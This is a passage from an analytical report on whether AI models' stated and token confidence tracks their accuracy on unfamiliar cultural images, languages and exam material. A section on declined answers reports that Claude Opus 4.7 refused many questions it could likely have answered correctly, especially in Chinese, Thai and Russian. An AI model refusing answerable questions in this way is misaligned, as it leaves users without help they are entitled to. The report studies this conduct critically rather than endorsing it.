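| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 93.5% | 35.1% | 0.95 | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 70.4% | 43.8% | 0.95 | 99.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 44.4% | 18.8% | 0.95 | 100.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.7% | 61.1% | 0.85 | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 47.2% | 13.1% | 0.60 | 9.8% |
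| All five | 69.9% | 37.7% | 0.85 | 83.8% |

Overall, 83.8% of false acceptances had a confidence of at least 0.8. The median confidence was 0.85 for false acceptances and 0.95 for correct ones.

### Why a confidence threshold can fail

The difference between those medians suggests that confidence is somewhat informative, since models tended to be a little less confident when they were wrong. A company might hope to use it as a filter, accepting answers above a certain confidence and sending the rest to a person.

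To see how this could work out, suppose a model receives 1,000 true claims and 1,000 false ones. It accepts 700 of the true claims and 380 of the false ones, close to the averages in the test. It uses only three levels of confidence:

| Confidence | Correct acceptances | False acceptances |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60% | 44% |
| 0.85 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.70 | 10% | 16% |

These invented percentages match both medians, and 84% of the false acceptances have a confidence of 0.8 or more. The AUROC is 58%, so correct acceptances have higher confidence than false ones slightly more often than chance. The next table shows what happens when the company applies a threshold.

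| Rule | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Share of accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every yes | 700 | 380 | 35% |
| Accept a yes at 0.8 or more | 630 | 319 | 34% |
| Accept a yes at 0.9 or more | 420 | 167 | 28% |

A threshold of 0.8 barely changes the share of accepted claims that are false. Raising it to 0.9 removes more than half of the false acceptances but also 280 correct ones, and 28% of the claims still accepted are false.

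The real models may rank their answers even less well than this example suggests, because the medians of 0.85 and 0.95 combine all five models. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually states lower confidence than Gemini or Qwen, and the published rates imply that it made about 37% of the false acceptances but only 26% of the correct ones. That alone could lower the median for false acceptances, even if no model was less confident when it was wrong.

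Gemini and both Qwen models had a median confidence of 0.95 for false acceptances, the same as the median for correct acceptances across all models. A confidence threshold of 0.8 would remove at most 2.4% of these models' false acceptances.

Zhang and Wang name Claude Opus 5 as the exception, because only 9.8% of its false acceptances had a confidence of 0.8 or more. With a threshold of 0.8, it would accept only about 1.3% of all false claims. This shows that a model can have low confidence in its mistakes on this task. But Opus also rejects more than half of the true claims, and the researchers don't report its confidence in the ones it accepts. If that confidence is also mostly below 0.8, the threshold would reject nearly everything.

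The sample is also small. The researchers tested Opus on fewer claims because it cost more to run, and the published rates imply only about 40 false acceptances, about four of them with high confidence. Opus is the most promising of the five for this kind of filter, but its confidence in correct acceptances would have to be much higher for the filter to be useful.

### When the user suggests a location

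People often tell a chat model roughly where they took a photo. In another part of their study, Zhang and Wang added a true but imprecise hint, such as "I took this photo near [a place up to 6 kilometres away]", and asked for the neighbourhood and building.

At 65 sites, fewer than half of the models' answers without a hint were within a kilometre of the truth. When the models were given a hint, their answers at these sites were typically as far from the truth as the hint itself, at least for hints within 3 kilometres. This is what would happen if the models just repeated the hint. At the other 44 sites, the picture had more influence, and the typical error was between 24% and 69% of the hint's distance from the truth.

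The models repeated the hint about equally often whether or not the suggested place was a common reference point. They named it in 24.4% of answers when people commonly used it to describe where they were, and in 22.9% when hardly anyone did.

A hint could also make models more confident. If a user says that an Acehnese wedding photograph was taken "near Padang", in West Sumatra, a model might name the wrong region with more confidence than it would without the hint. The researchers had the models state their confidence in both the neighbourhood and the building, so they have the data to test this, but they published only how hints affected the answers.

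### No confidence figures by continent or city

TimeSpot, IMAGEO-Bench, GeoSEAN and GeoContext all measure confidence in some form, but none publishes confidence averages by continent, country or city. Readers therefore cannot calculate a tracking gap between familiar and unfamiliar places from the published results.

Li and colleagues come closest to showing whether a model is less sure in the regions where it does worse. They plot each prediction by latitude and longitude and colour it by the model's confidence. However, places on different continents can share a latitude, and the plots give no averages, so they can't be used to compare confidence between regions.

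Researchers could fill part of this gap without running new tests, because Zhang and Wang have released the raw answers from their location checks, including the confidence figures. Their 100 photographs from 30 cities provide only about three per city, but that might be enough to compare continents. The comparison would still cover mostly well-known places, because Zhang and Wang chose the cities from lists of tourist destinations and needed plenty of street-level imagery for each one.

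IMAGEO-Bench covers 123 countries, so it would suit a wider comparison, although its 148 African photographs would give only a rough figure for the continent. Asking models for a percentage instead of a rating from 1 to 5 would let researchers compare confidence directly with accuracy.

### Recognising a place and understanding its culture

A model can recognise where a photograph was taken without understanding what it shows. In one IMAGEO-Bench example, Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified a street as being in Jakarta, with the highest confidence. It relied on Indonesian road signs about bus lanes and a number plate beginning with B, the code for the Jakarta area. It could have used the same clues to locate a photograph of a wedding procession on that street without recognising any of the clothes.

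Text accounts for much of the models' success. Li and colleagues found that o3 named the right city for 46.6% of street photographs with visible text, but for 24.0% of those without it. Gemini's accuracy fell from 48.8% to 21.0%. A single readable sign can justify high confidence even when the country was rare in the training data. Confidence might therefore match accuracy more closely in geolocation than in questions about dress or food, where the images often contain no text.

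TimeSpot, which contains less text, shows that a model can be good at naming the country without being good at interpreting the rest of the scene. Gemini 2.5 Flash named the right country more often than a group of geology and geography graduates did (77.3% compared with 67.9%), but it identified the season correctly only 50.9% of the time, compared with 86.6% for the graduates.

People in a photograph can also influence the answer. Niccoli and colleagues used an image generator to insert a person into 329 photographs, varying the person's apparent race, gender and clothing while keeping the location the same. When the person's apparent race did not match the region, the share of answers on roughly the right continent fell by 16% to 47%. For some groups, a person who did match the region made the answers more accurate. Separate tests showed that neither the slight background changes caused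 by the editing nor the area the person covered fully explained the drop.

These models evidently treat faces and clothes as clues to the location, which is often reasonable but fails when people travel. A photograph of an Acehnese couple marrying in London could lead a model to answer "Indonesia", which would be the wrong location even though the model had recognised something true about the couple. In a photograph from Aceh, the same clues would lead to the right country, and the model might be very confident even if it couldn't tell Acehnese dress from Minangkabau dress. To find out how confident models are about the dress, researchers have to ask about it directly.

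## Asking models how sure they are about Japanese and Vietnamese material

The simplest way to find out how confident a chat model is about a picture is to ask it for a percentage. When researchers did this with photographs taken in Japan and pages from Vietnamese exams, most models stated far more confidence than their accuracy justified. But chat models are also overconfident on ordinary tests, which serve as the comparison for familiar material.

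### Stated confidence on ordinary tests

Xuan and colleagues published results for ten models on exam questions with images, questions about videos, factual questions and visual mathematics. Apart from OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, the models had an expected calibration error (ECE) above 25 points in most tests. The table shows the results for GPT-4.1, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2025.

| Test | Accuracy | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
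|---|---|---|---|
| Video questions: perception | 74.9 | 22.5 | 97.4 |
| Exam questions (MMMU-Pro) | 65.0 | 32.1 | 97.1 |
| Video questions: comprehension | 62.3 | 34.2 | 96.5 |
| Mathematics (MathVista) | 47.9 | 48.5 | 96.4 |
| Mathematics (MathVision) | 43.0 | 53.5 | 96.5 |
| Video questions: adaptation | 40.8 | 54.9 | 95.7 |

*Accuracy and confidence in percent, ECE in points.*

The last column is the sum of accuracy and ECE. This is the highest mean confidence possible, because mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE. Mean confidence equals the sum if the model is overconfident in every bin. The published curves for MathVision show most models overconfident across a wide range of confidence levels, so their true mean confidence is probably close to the figures in this column.

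GPT-4.1 appears to have stated a mean confidence of about 96% or 97% on every test, while its accuracy ranged from 41% to 75%. Between the easiest and hardest video questions, accuracy fell by 34 points and confidence by about 2, a tracking gap of +32 points. None of this gap comes from a change of culture.

The o3 model, which reasons with images as well as text before it answers, did much better. Its ECE was only 4.7 points on the exam questions and 11.1 on MathVision, but it was poorly calibrated on MathVista, with an ECE of 24.2.

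Images seem to make calibration worse than text does. In another test, Xuan and colleagues gave models the same problem as either an image or text, such as a function shown as a plot or written as an equation. GPT-4.1's ECE was 21.6 points with images and 13.1 with text. For Qwen2.5-VL 72B, a large open model, it was 43.1 with images and 20.0 with text. Putting the whole question inside the image also lowered accuracy and worsened calibration, even for o3.

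### Token confidence on ordinary photographs

Token confidence can be just as unresponsive. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* measured it for a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL on 2,000 questions from VQAv2, a standard set of questions about everyday photographs. The model's weights were stored at only 4 bits each to save memory. It answered 55.6% correctly, but its mean token confidence was 0.999 (the figure mentioned earlier), giving an ECE of 44.3 points.

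The same model also wrote captions for 2,000 everyday photographs. All its confidence scores were again above 0.9, and 91.1% of the captions counted as correct, so its ECE was only 8.7 points. The scoring was lenient, since one matching word was enough. But the comparison shows that a model can look fairly well calibrated on one task and extremely overconfident on another without its confidence changing much.

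*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* suggests that short answers may contribute to the problem, because a model trained to follow instructions can put nearly all its probability on one word, right or wrong. A difference as small as 0.9990 versus 0.9999 might still separate some right answers from wrong ones, but no ordinary threshold would catch the errors.

### Japanese Uncertain Scenes

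In December 2023, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro tested models' stated confidence on Japanese Uncertain Scenes, their dataset of 39 private photographs from Japan. The photographs were not online at the time, so the models could not have seen them in training.

| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 51.2% | 62.6% | +11 |
| Gemini Pro Vision | 50.0% | 88.4% | +38 |

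With only 39 answers, chance alone could move the measured accuracy by about 16 points in either direction (the usual 95% margin, 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 39)). GPT-4V's gap is within that margin, so the test doesn't show that it was overconfident. Gemini Pro Vision's gap is more than twice the margin and is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Only a few of the 42 published questions about the 39 photographs depend on knowing Japanese food or customs, for example by recognising okonomiyaki (a savoury pancake) or a Japanese graveyard. Sixteen ask the model to count something, such as sushi pieces, lamps or train carriages, and about as many ask for a location or the name of a landmark.

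A person could not reasonably answer seven of the counting questions, such as how many birds are in a large flock. The ideal response is to give no number and state 0% confidence, as GPT-4V did for the birds, but such responses shrink the overall gap between confidence and accuracy. If GPT-4V had responded this way to all seven, its confidence on the other 35 questions would have been about 75% and its accuracy 61%, a gap of 14 points instead of 11.

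For six of the counting questions, the researchers also asked each model for a range that it was 95% sure contained the right number. They published five of these ranges for each model, and none of the ten contained the right answer. For a tray of 201 sushi pieces, GPT-4V gave a range of 155 to 159. The models were seriously overconfident, but they might have done no better with images of more familiar food.

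Groot and Valdenegro-Toro included no photographs from other countries, so we can't tell from their results whether Japanese scenes made the models more overconfident. Japan is also a weak test of how models handle unfamiliar material. The photographs come from Tokyo, Kyoto, Osaka, Hiroshima and a town near Mount Fuji, which are all heavily photographed, and Japan was among the countries whose dishes models identified best in tests by Kim and colleagues.

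### Vietnamese exam and driving questions

A larger test, *VMMU* (Dang, Vo and colleagues, 2025), uses 2,548 multiple-choice questions from Vietnam's national high school graduation exam, driving tests and IQ tests. Each question is a single image containing the Vietnamese text, the options and a diagram, map or traffic scene. After a model chose an option, the researchers asked in a second message how confident it was.

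| Model | Accuracy | Stated confidence | Overconfidence gap | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 51.6% | 96.8% | +45.2 | 48.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.3% | 93.2% | +21.9 | 33.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.6% | 76.1% | +25.5 | 28.5 |
| o3 | 74.0% | 56.7% | −17.3 | 17.7 |

*Gaps and ECE in points.*

GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were about equally accurate, but their stated confidence differed by 21 points. The most accurate of the four models, o3, was the least confident. It was also the least confident of the ten models in the IMAGEO-Bench geolocation test.

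Dang, Vo and colleagues describe o3 as more conservative and better calibrated than the other models. It has the lowest ECE, at 17.7 points, but nearly all of that is underconfidence, since its confidence was 17.3 points below its accuracy. Someone who discarded every o3 answer below 60% confidence would probably lose many correct ones.

Gemini's figures are harder to explain. Its ECE is 34 points but its overconfidence gap is only 22, so it must have been underconfident on some answers and more overconfident on the rest than the gap suggests. But with a mean confidence of 93.2%, it had little room for underconfidence. The numbers would fit if it had stated 0% confidence for about 6% of its answers, nearly all of them right, and about 99% for the others, of which only 70% were right. Its least confident answers would then have been its most reliable. The accuracy and confidence figures may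 also not cover exactly the same answers. The gap is therefore a safer estimate of Gemini's overconfidence than the ECE.

### Whether Vietnamese material made the models overconfident

GPT-4.1's 45-point gap on the Vietnamese questions is what one would expect from a model whose stated confidence is the same for everything, so it is not strong evidence that models are overconfident about unfamiliar material in particular. Its confidence on those questions was 96.8%, almost the same as the 96% or 97% it appears to have had on the tests by Xuan and colleagues. On the MathVision problems, it was about equally confident but less accurate than on the Vietnamese questions.

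The results by subject are also evidence against unfamiliarity as the explanation. GPT-4.1 did best on geography and driving questions, which depend most on knowledge of Vietnam, with accuracies of 69.9% and 66.2%. Chance is 33% on the driving test, compared with about 25% on the others. Its accuracy was between 43% and 46% on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and IQ questions, which are much the same everywhere.

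The models mostly struggled with reasoning about diagrams, not with the language. When the researchers translated 210 questions into English, including the text in the diagrams, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell by about 1 point, and the average for five models fell by 2.5 points.

The comparison with ordinary tests gives a different result for o3, which was less confident on the Vietnamese questions but no less accurate. Its accuracy was 74.0% on those questions and 73.7% on MMMU-Pro, the exam test in Xuan and colleagues' study. Its ECE of 4.7 points on MMMU-Pro means that its confidence there was between 69% and 78.4%. On the Vietnamese questions, its confidence was only 56.7%, at least 12 points lower. The tracking gap is between −13 and −22 points.

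One possible reason is that o3 became too cautious with Vietnamese material. But the studies also asked for confidence in different ways, and the Vietnamese questions were inside the images, while MMMU-Pro's were mostly in text. Any of these differences could have lowered o3's confidence. Testing the same model on English exam pages, with the same follow-up question, would help separate their effects.

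One experiment in the Vietnamese study may help explain why confidence might not change in response to a picture. The researchers supplied the question as text and only the diagram as an image, then repeated the test without the diagram. On average, 42% of the models' errors with the diagram were the same wrong option they had chosen without it. Picking wrong options at random would have produced a figure of at most a little over a third. Some options may be tempting, but the result suggests that models often keep an answer they would have given without seeing the diagram. If their confidence in such an answer also comes from the text, an unfamiliar picture will not lower it.

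These questions do not test whether models recognize dress, food or ceremonies. Dang, Vo and colleagues leave Vietnamese cultural scenes to future work, because those images would need to be collected and checked differently. They also tested newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, which reached 86.3% accuracy, but published confidence figures only for the four models in the table.

### Stated and token confidence on damaged photographs

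A model's stated confidence can stay the same even when its token confidence contains useful information about its errors. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) measured both on the same answers. The study asked models to identify the dish in each of 100 food photographs from four options. It then damaged the photographs in six ways, including blur, compression, glare and darkness, at three levels of severity.

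The mean stated confidence of Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, was between 87% and 90% under every condition. Its token confidence, averaged over the words of the answer, separated right answers from wrong ones much better than its stated confidence did. The table shows this separation as AUROC, for which 50% is chance.

| Photographs | Accuracy | Approximate number of errors | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token confidence |
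|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 99% | 1 | 49% | 92% |
| Medium darkness | 92% | 8 | 61% | 92% |
| Severe loss of resolution | 92% | 8 | 50% | 95% |
| Severe glare | 87% | 13 | 69% | 91% |
| Severe darkness | 22% | 78 | 68% | 62% |

The model made only one mistake on the undamaged photographs, so the 92% means that this one wrong answer had lower token confidence than 92% of the right ones. The three conditions with 8 to 13 errors are better evidence, though still limited, and token confidence had a clear advantage in all of them.

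In severe darkness, neither stated nor token confidence was much use as a guide to accuracy. Accuracy fell by 77 points, while stated confidence fell by 2.9 and token confidence by 5.7, leaving tracking gaps of about +74 and +71 points. Similarly, in the satellite results, models stayed confident when cloud covered the view.

Temperature scaling made calibration worse in severe darkness. Ferdous fitted a temperature of 0.5 on undamaged photographs, where confidence was slightly too low. Raising confidence reduced ECE on those photographs from 9.0 points to 0.2 but increased it in severe darkness from 65.0 to 75.6.

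### Larger models and reduced precision

Ferdous (2026), in *Bigger or Cheaper?*, repeated the test with three versions of Qwen2-VL to see how size and reduced precision affect confidence.

| Version | Accuracy | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion parameters, 16-bit | 90.4% | 56% | 95% |
| 2 billion parameters, 4-bit | 88.8% | 61% | 80% |
| 7 billion parameters, 4-bit | 93.5% | 69% | 98% |

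*Averages over undamaged photographs and all 18 kinds of damage.*

Storing the small model at 4 bits reduced its accuracy only slightly but made its token confidence much less informative. Moving to the larger model more than made up for that loss of information. Stated confidence improved less with size, so the difference between the two measures grew from 19 points to 29.

The larger model's token confidence also fell appropriately on damaged photographs. Ferdous chose a threshold at which the model answered 90% of the undamaged photographs and applied it to the damaged ones. In severe darkness, the model answered only 39% of the questions and got all of those right. The small 4-bit model, at its own threshold, answered 48% with 88% accuracy. Confidence can therefore remain a good signal of error when the pictures change greatly, at least when the task is to choose among four dishes.

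The follow-up also casts some doubt on the size of the collapse in the first study. In severe darkness, the same 16-bit small model was right 60% of the time, compared with 22% in the first study. Both studies used the same number of photographs, from the same source and darkened by the same amount, so a difference in the prompts is a likely reason. If 60% is closer to the truth, the tracking gap in severe darkness would be roughly half as large, though still far from zero.

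These results seem to conflict with the constant 0.999 from Qwen2.5-VL. That model also had 7 billion parameters and 4-bit weights, so neither size nor reduced precision is enough to explain the difference. But the models belong to different generations, and one had to choose a dish from a list while the other gave short free-form answers. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* also measured calibration instead of AUROC. Token confidence is therefore worth checking for each model and task, but a developer can't assume it will be informative.

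Models sometimes fail to state a usable confidence number. SmolVLM, another small model in the first Ferdous study, gave one in only one of five trial attempts, and the small 4-bit version of Qwen2-VL did so for 64% of its answers. In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026), a study of open models, 4% to 11% of answers in each test lacked one. If models leave out the number more often on difficult pictures, the average confidence on those pictures will be misleading.

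Research on text-only models suggests why stated confidence can be so stable. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) cites a finding that stated confidence hardly changed when researchers kept the question and swapped the answer. If confidence depends mainly on the kind of question, users can't use it to decide which answers to doubt. The paper also cites work showing that vision-language models' confidence changes little when images are damaged, a problem that some new training methods try to correct.

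None of this shows what happens when a model can see an object clearly but doesn't know what it is, as with Acehnese wedding dress. Ferdous's method would work for testing this, using photographs of local dress instead of damaged pictures of food.

### No country-by-country results for cultural photographs

No study published by early December 2026, including those of the newest models, appears to report both confidence and accuracy by country for photographs of dress, food or customs. Some come close but lack one of these elements.

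*Once Correct, Still Wrong* (2026) uses cultural images from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa to test whether models that recognise a true statement about a picture also accept a false one. Its results combine all the countries, and its true-or-false format doesn't measure how confident a model is. *MSQA* (2026) measures stated confidence on cultural questions and reports severe overconfidence, but its questions have no images.

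The dish experiment by Kim and colleagues comes closest to measuring confidence on cultural images. They showed dishes with food or scenery from the same country, another country on the same continent, or a different continent. Accuracy was highest and answers varied least when everything came from the same country, and the reverse was true when the added material came from a different continent.

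Varied answers don't necessarily indicate low confidence. A model that always named the country of the street behind the dish would give very varied answers, even if it stated 95% confidence every time. If the varied answers do indicate low confidence, confidence fell along with accuracy, which would be encouraging.

Researchers could fill this gap with existing test sets. CulturalVQA has a little over 200 questions per country. If a model's accuracy was 85% for one country and 55% for another, the margin of error on the difference would be about 8 or 9 points. That is small enough to detect a tracking gap of 26 points, as in the invented example at the start, but too large to detect a gap of 5 points. CVQA averages about 330 questions per country, which would reduce the margin to between 6 and 7 points.

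For each question, the researchers would need to record whether the answer was right, the confidence percentage the model stated and, where available, its token confidence. They would also need to check the answer key with local people and separate the effect of cultural unfamiliarity from that of difficulty, since GPT-4.1 was just as overconfident on hard mathematics as on Vietnamese exams. The fairest comparison would match questions by how hard local people find them, so that a question about Acehnese dress is as easy for someone in Aceh as a question about a white wedding dress is for someone in Ohio.

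## Cultural questions without images

When a model is confidently wrong about a photograph of Acehnese wedding dress, it may have misread the image. It may also have processed the image correctly, but with confidence that doesn't reflect its limited knowledge of Aceh. If the model is still overconfident when a written question names the dress and includes no image, poor vision can't be the reason.

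All the results below come from text-only questions. They can show whether a model's confidence reflects the limits of its cultural knowledge, but not how much an unfamiliar image adds to any miscalibration. Xuan and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 was worse calibrated on problems shown as images than on the same problems in text, so text results may understate overconfidence about photographs.

### Local facts in 11 languages

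*MSQA*, a test published in July 2026, has 1,064 questions in 11 languages. Native speakers wrote the questions from local sources such as encyclopedias, legal texts and regional forums, and each has one short, checkable answer. One question is how many times mourners strike a gong at a funeral among the Murut Kolor, a people of Borneo.

The researchers ran 21 models on every question. In a separate test, they asked for a confidence from 0 to 100 with each answer. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when they gave a confidence above 90%.

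| Model | Right answers | ECE | Highest possible mean confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 44.5% | 34.1 | 79% |
| Doubao 2.0 Lite | 38.3% | 56.8 | 95% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 39.0% | 58.9 | 98% |
| Qwen3-Next | 24.9% | 68.2 | 93% |

*ECE in percentage points. The last column adds accuracy and ECE, as for GPT-4.1 in the previous section.*

GPT-5.2 had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the models and Qwen3-Next the highest. Qwen3-Next's ECE was probably higher than DeepSeek's and Doubao's because it got more questions wrong, not because it stated higher confidence. All three seem to have stated well over 90% confidence on average. GPT-5.2 stated lower confidence, but it was still far too confident for its accuracy.

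The last column assumes that the models were as accurate in the confidence test as in the main one, which used a different prompt. That can't be quite right for Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most accurate model. Its accuracy of 67.9% and ECE of 39.1 points add up to more than 100%, so either it was less accurate in the confidence test or it was underconfident on some answers. The confidence prompt may also have raised the numbers by telling each model that it was a cultural expert with encyclopedic knowledge, although it warned the model not to overstate what it knew.

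*MSQA* gives scores for each language but no confidence or calibration figures, so a tracking gap can't be calculated. Results on the English questions suggest that much of the overconfidence has little to do with foreign cultures. Qwen3-Next got at most 39.8% of those questions right. If it was about as confident in English as in the other languages, its overconfidence gap in English was over 50 points.

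GPT-5.5 scored higher on the French, Russian and Korean questions than on the English ones. One English question is about which symbol the Wade pottery company put in its maker's mark in 1947, and few people in England could answer it. The test therefore measures confidence about obscure local facts, including English ones.

A few answers in the key may also be wrong. A published example gives 1916 instead of 1815 as the year Brazil became a united kingdom with Portugal. This may be a misprint in the paper, but if the test contains the same date, a model that confidently gives the right year would be marked wrong.

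### How choosing hard questions creates overconfidence

The researchers wanted questions that would challenge current models, so they ran each candidate question five times on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao. If models answered a question correctly in more than three runs, reviewers rechecked it and could revise it, replace it or move it to another difficulty level. Writers could also try their questions on commercial models before submitting them.

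This kind of selection can make even a perfectly calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 1,000 candidate questions with 80% confidence each and gets 800 right. The reviewers then discard some of the questions it got right:

| Questions discarded | Questions left | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 80% | 80% | 0 |
| Half of those it got right | 600 | 67% | 80% | +13 |
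| Three quarters of those it got right | 400 | 50% | 80% | +30 |

The model has not changed, but the test now consists mainly of questions on which its confidence was misplaced. If the model had been more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, discarding right answers would have lowered its mean confidence less than its accuracy.

The effect is strongest for models that make the same mistakes as the models used to select the questions. Those models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and ByteDance, the maker of Doubao. Gemini 3.1 Pro led the ranking by 13 points, perhaps partly because no Gemini model was used in the selection.

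*MSQA* acknowledges possible selection effects but doesn't report how many questions the reviewers replaced. Selection is very unlikely to explain the worst results, though. Suppose Qwen3-Next had been calibrated on the original candidates, with 93% confidence and 93% accuracy. The reviewers would have had to remove about 91 of every 100 candidates, all of which it had answered correctly, to lower its accuracy to 25%.

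Hard questions also tend to produce overconfidence without any selection. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and Bien, 2026), a preregistered study, found that models were more overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. A test of obscure cultural facts would therefore show overconfidence even if the models treated every culture alike.

### Models that decline to answer

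A model can also signal uncertainty by not answering. *MSQA* counts a response as declined if the model refuses, says it is unsure, or offers only background without a definite answer.

| Model | Right | Declined | Wrong | Right among attempted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.9 | 2.6 | 29.6 | 69.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.1 | 1.7 | 43.2 | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1 | 17.8 | 34.1 | 58.5 |
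| Claude Opus 4.7 | 39.5 | 38.8 | 21.7 | 64.5 |

*All figures in percent.*

Claude Opus 4.7 gave half as many wrong answers as GPT-5.5, but also fewer right ones. It is the more useful of the two if a wrong answer does more than about 0.73 times as much harm as a right answer does good. Gemini gave far more right answers, so Opus 4.7 is more useful than Gemini only if a wrong answer does at least 3.6 times as much harm as a right answer does good.

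Comparing the two Claude models gives a rough idea of how well the more cautious one chose which extra questions to decline. Opus 4.7 declined 21 percentage points more often than Opus 4.6, and it gave 12.4 points fewer wrong answers and 8.6 points fewer right ones. Assuming the two models know about the same amount, about 59% of the extra refusals seem to have replaced wrong answers, compared with 42% if Opus 4.6 had started declining questions at random. The extra refusals were better than random, but many still replaced right answers.

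The scores by language suggest that Opus 4.7 was more cautious in some languages than in others. Each score combines accuracy over all questions with accuracy over attempted ones, so a model that declines many questions scores badly. Opus 4.7 scored 11.3 in Chinese, 16.9 in Thai and 30.8 in Russian, while Opus 4.6 scored 43.9, 51.0 and 59.0.

*MSQA* presents these low scores as a sign of uneven cultural knowledge. More likely, Opus 4.7 declined most questions in these languages, since a newer model is unlikely to have lost so much knowledge. If 60% of its attempted Chinese answers were right, a score of 11.3 would mean that it declined about 90% of the questions. But Opus 4.6 did better in all three languages than in Japanese or Malay, so the refusals would have been most common in languages where the model had relatively good knowledge, and they would be of little help to a user in Bangkok.

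### The same questions in 14 languages

Du and colleagues compared 25 decision models in English and 13 other languages. Developers trained these models to return a probability for each option instead of writing an answer, and these probabilities serve as the models' confidence.

On average, accuracy fell by 3.5 points and confidence by 1.8, leaving a tracking gap of +1.6 points after rounding. The gap was positive in 301 of the 325 combinations of model and language.

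| Language | Change in accuracy | Change in confidence | Tracking gap | Confidence drop as a share of accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | +3.5 | 53% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | +2.7 | 64% |
| Thai | −5.0 | −2.4 | +2.7 | 48% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | +2.3 | 44% |
| Indonesian | −2.3 | −0.8 | +1.5 | 35% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | +0.8 | 53% |
| Malay | −1.6 | −1.3 | +0.3 | 81% |

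*Changes from English in points, averaged over 25 models, for seven of the 13 languages.*

Swahili had the largest gap, but mainly because accuracy fell so much. Confidence responded least in Indonesian, where accuracy fell only a little.

These models' confidence followed accuracy well on reasoning tasks, such as mathematics and logic, where both fell by 1.4 points. It followed accuracy less well on knowledge questions about school and university subjects, where accuracy fell by 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3. The tracking gap on these knowledge questions reached +8.4 points in Tamil. The largest gap for any type of task, +11.6 points, was for judging whether Swahili texts were harmful or toxic.

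Even a small average gap can affect an automated system. The researchers set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of the accepted English answers were right. With the same threshold, only 90% of the accepted Tamil answers were right, twice the English error rate. Setting a separate threshold for Tamil brought accuracy back to 95%, but the models then answered only 60% of the questions, compared with 86% in English.

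The true tracking gap may be somewhat larger than the average. The researchers had a language model translate 21% of the non-English questions, and the gap was about zero on these, compared with +1.9 points on questions translated by people. Machine translations may stay closer to the English wording, which makes them easier for the models. In a direct comparison on Tamil reading questions, the models got 92.6% right in the machine translation and 83.5% in the human one.

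### Confidence and the amount of text in a language

Resck, Sun and colleagues (October 2026) report a seemingly more reassuring result in *The Reliance Hypothesis*. They tested four small open models on the same 1,347 multiple-choice questions in eight languages. The models were more confident in languages with more text to learn from than in those with little.

| Language | Accuracy | Token confidence | Overconfidence gap | Tracking gap from English |
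|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 67% | 99% | +32 | |
| Chinese | 59% | 99% | +40 | +8 |
| Arabic | 50% | 98% | +48 | +16 |
| Swahili | 42% | 95% | +53 | +21 |
| Yoruba | 31% | 93% | +62 | +30 |

*Averages over the usable answers of four models, with gaps in points.*

The table shows that this result is compatible with Du and colleagues' result, because in both studies confidence moves in the right direction but not far enough. Confidence falls as text becomes scarcer, but from English to Yoruba it fell by only 6 points while accuracy fell by 36.

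In the October study, the models' confidence fell by only about a sixth as much as their accuracy, instead of half. One reason may be that the researchers measured confidence after each model had written out its reasoning, using the probability of the final option letter. By that point, the reasoning has usually settled on an option, so the model is almost certain to write the matching letter even if the reasoning is wrong. The decision models had also been trained specifically to return useful probabilities, and they were several times larger.

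The Yoruba figures are less reliable than the others because the models produced a usable answer to only 35% of the Yoruba questions, compared with 97% in English. Nearly 90% of the usable Yoruba answers came from two of the four models, so the Yoruba and English figures reflect different mixes of models.

Confidence can also fall too far. *Beyond the Final Layer* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured token confidence in eight families of models on a translated knowledge test. Seven of the eight had a higher ECE outside English. Llama 3's ECE rose from 4.6 points in English to an average of 23.1 in other languages because the model became underconfident, which made its tracking gap negative. How confidence responds to an unfamiliar language depends on the model's training. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident both in English and elsewhere.

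People often judge a chat model's confidence by the wording of its answers. According to *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 15.22% of GPT-4o's firmly worded answers to a translated knowledge test were wrong. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate when it sounded sure than when it sounded hesitant, but Llama 3.1 models were about equally accurate either way.

### Separating language from local knowledge

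These tests translate the questions without changing their subject matter. The questions Resck and colleagues used come from a test written in English, and among those that require geographical knowledge, 84.9% concern North America or Europe. A Yoruba version measures how well a model can use mostly Western knowledge in Yoruba, but it provides little evidence of whether the model's confidence drops when it lacks knowledge of Yoruba customs.

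Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, separated the two effects for accuracy. They asked about 80 models general questions and culture-specific ones, each in English and in a local language, for 13 languages. They then estimated each model's ability in every combination on a common scale and compared the differences:

knowledge gap = (local − English on cultural questions) − (local − English on general questions)

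The second bracket measures how much better or worse a model performs on general questions in the local language than in English. It averaged −0.79, which means that a model with a 70% chance of answering a general question correctly in English would have about a 51% chance in the local language.

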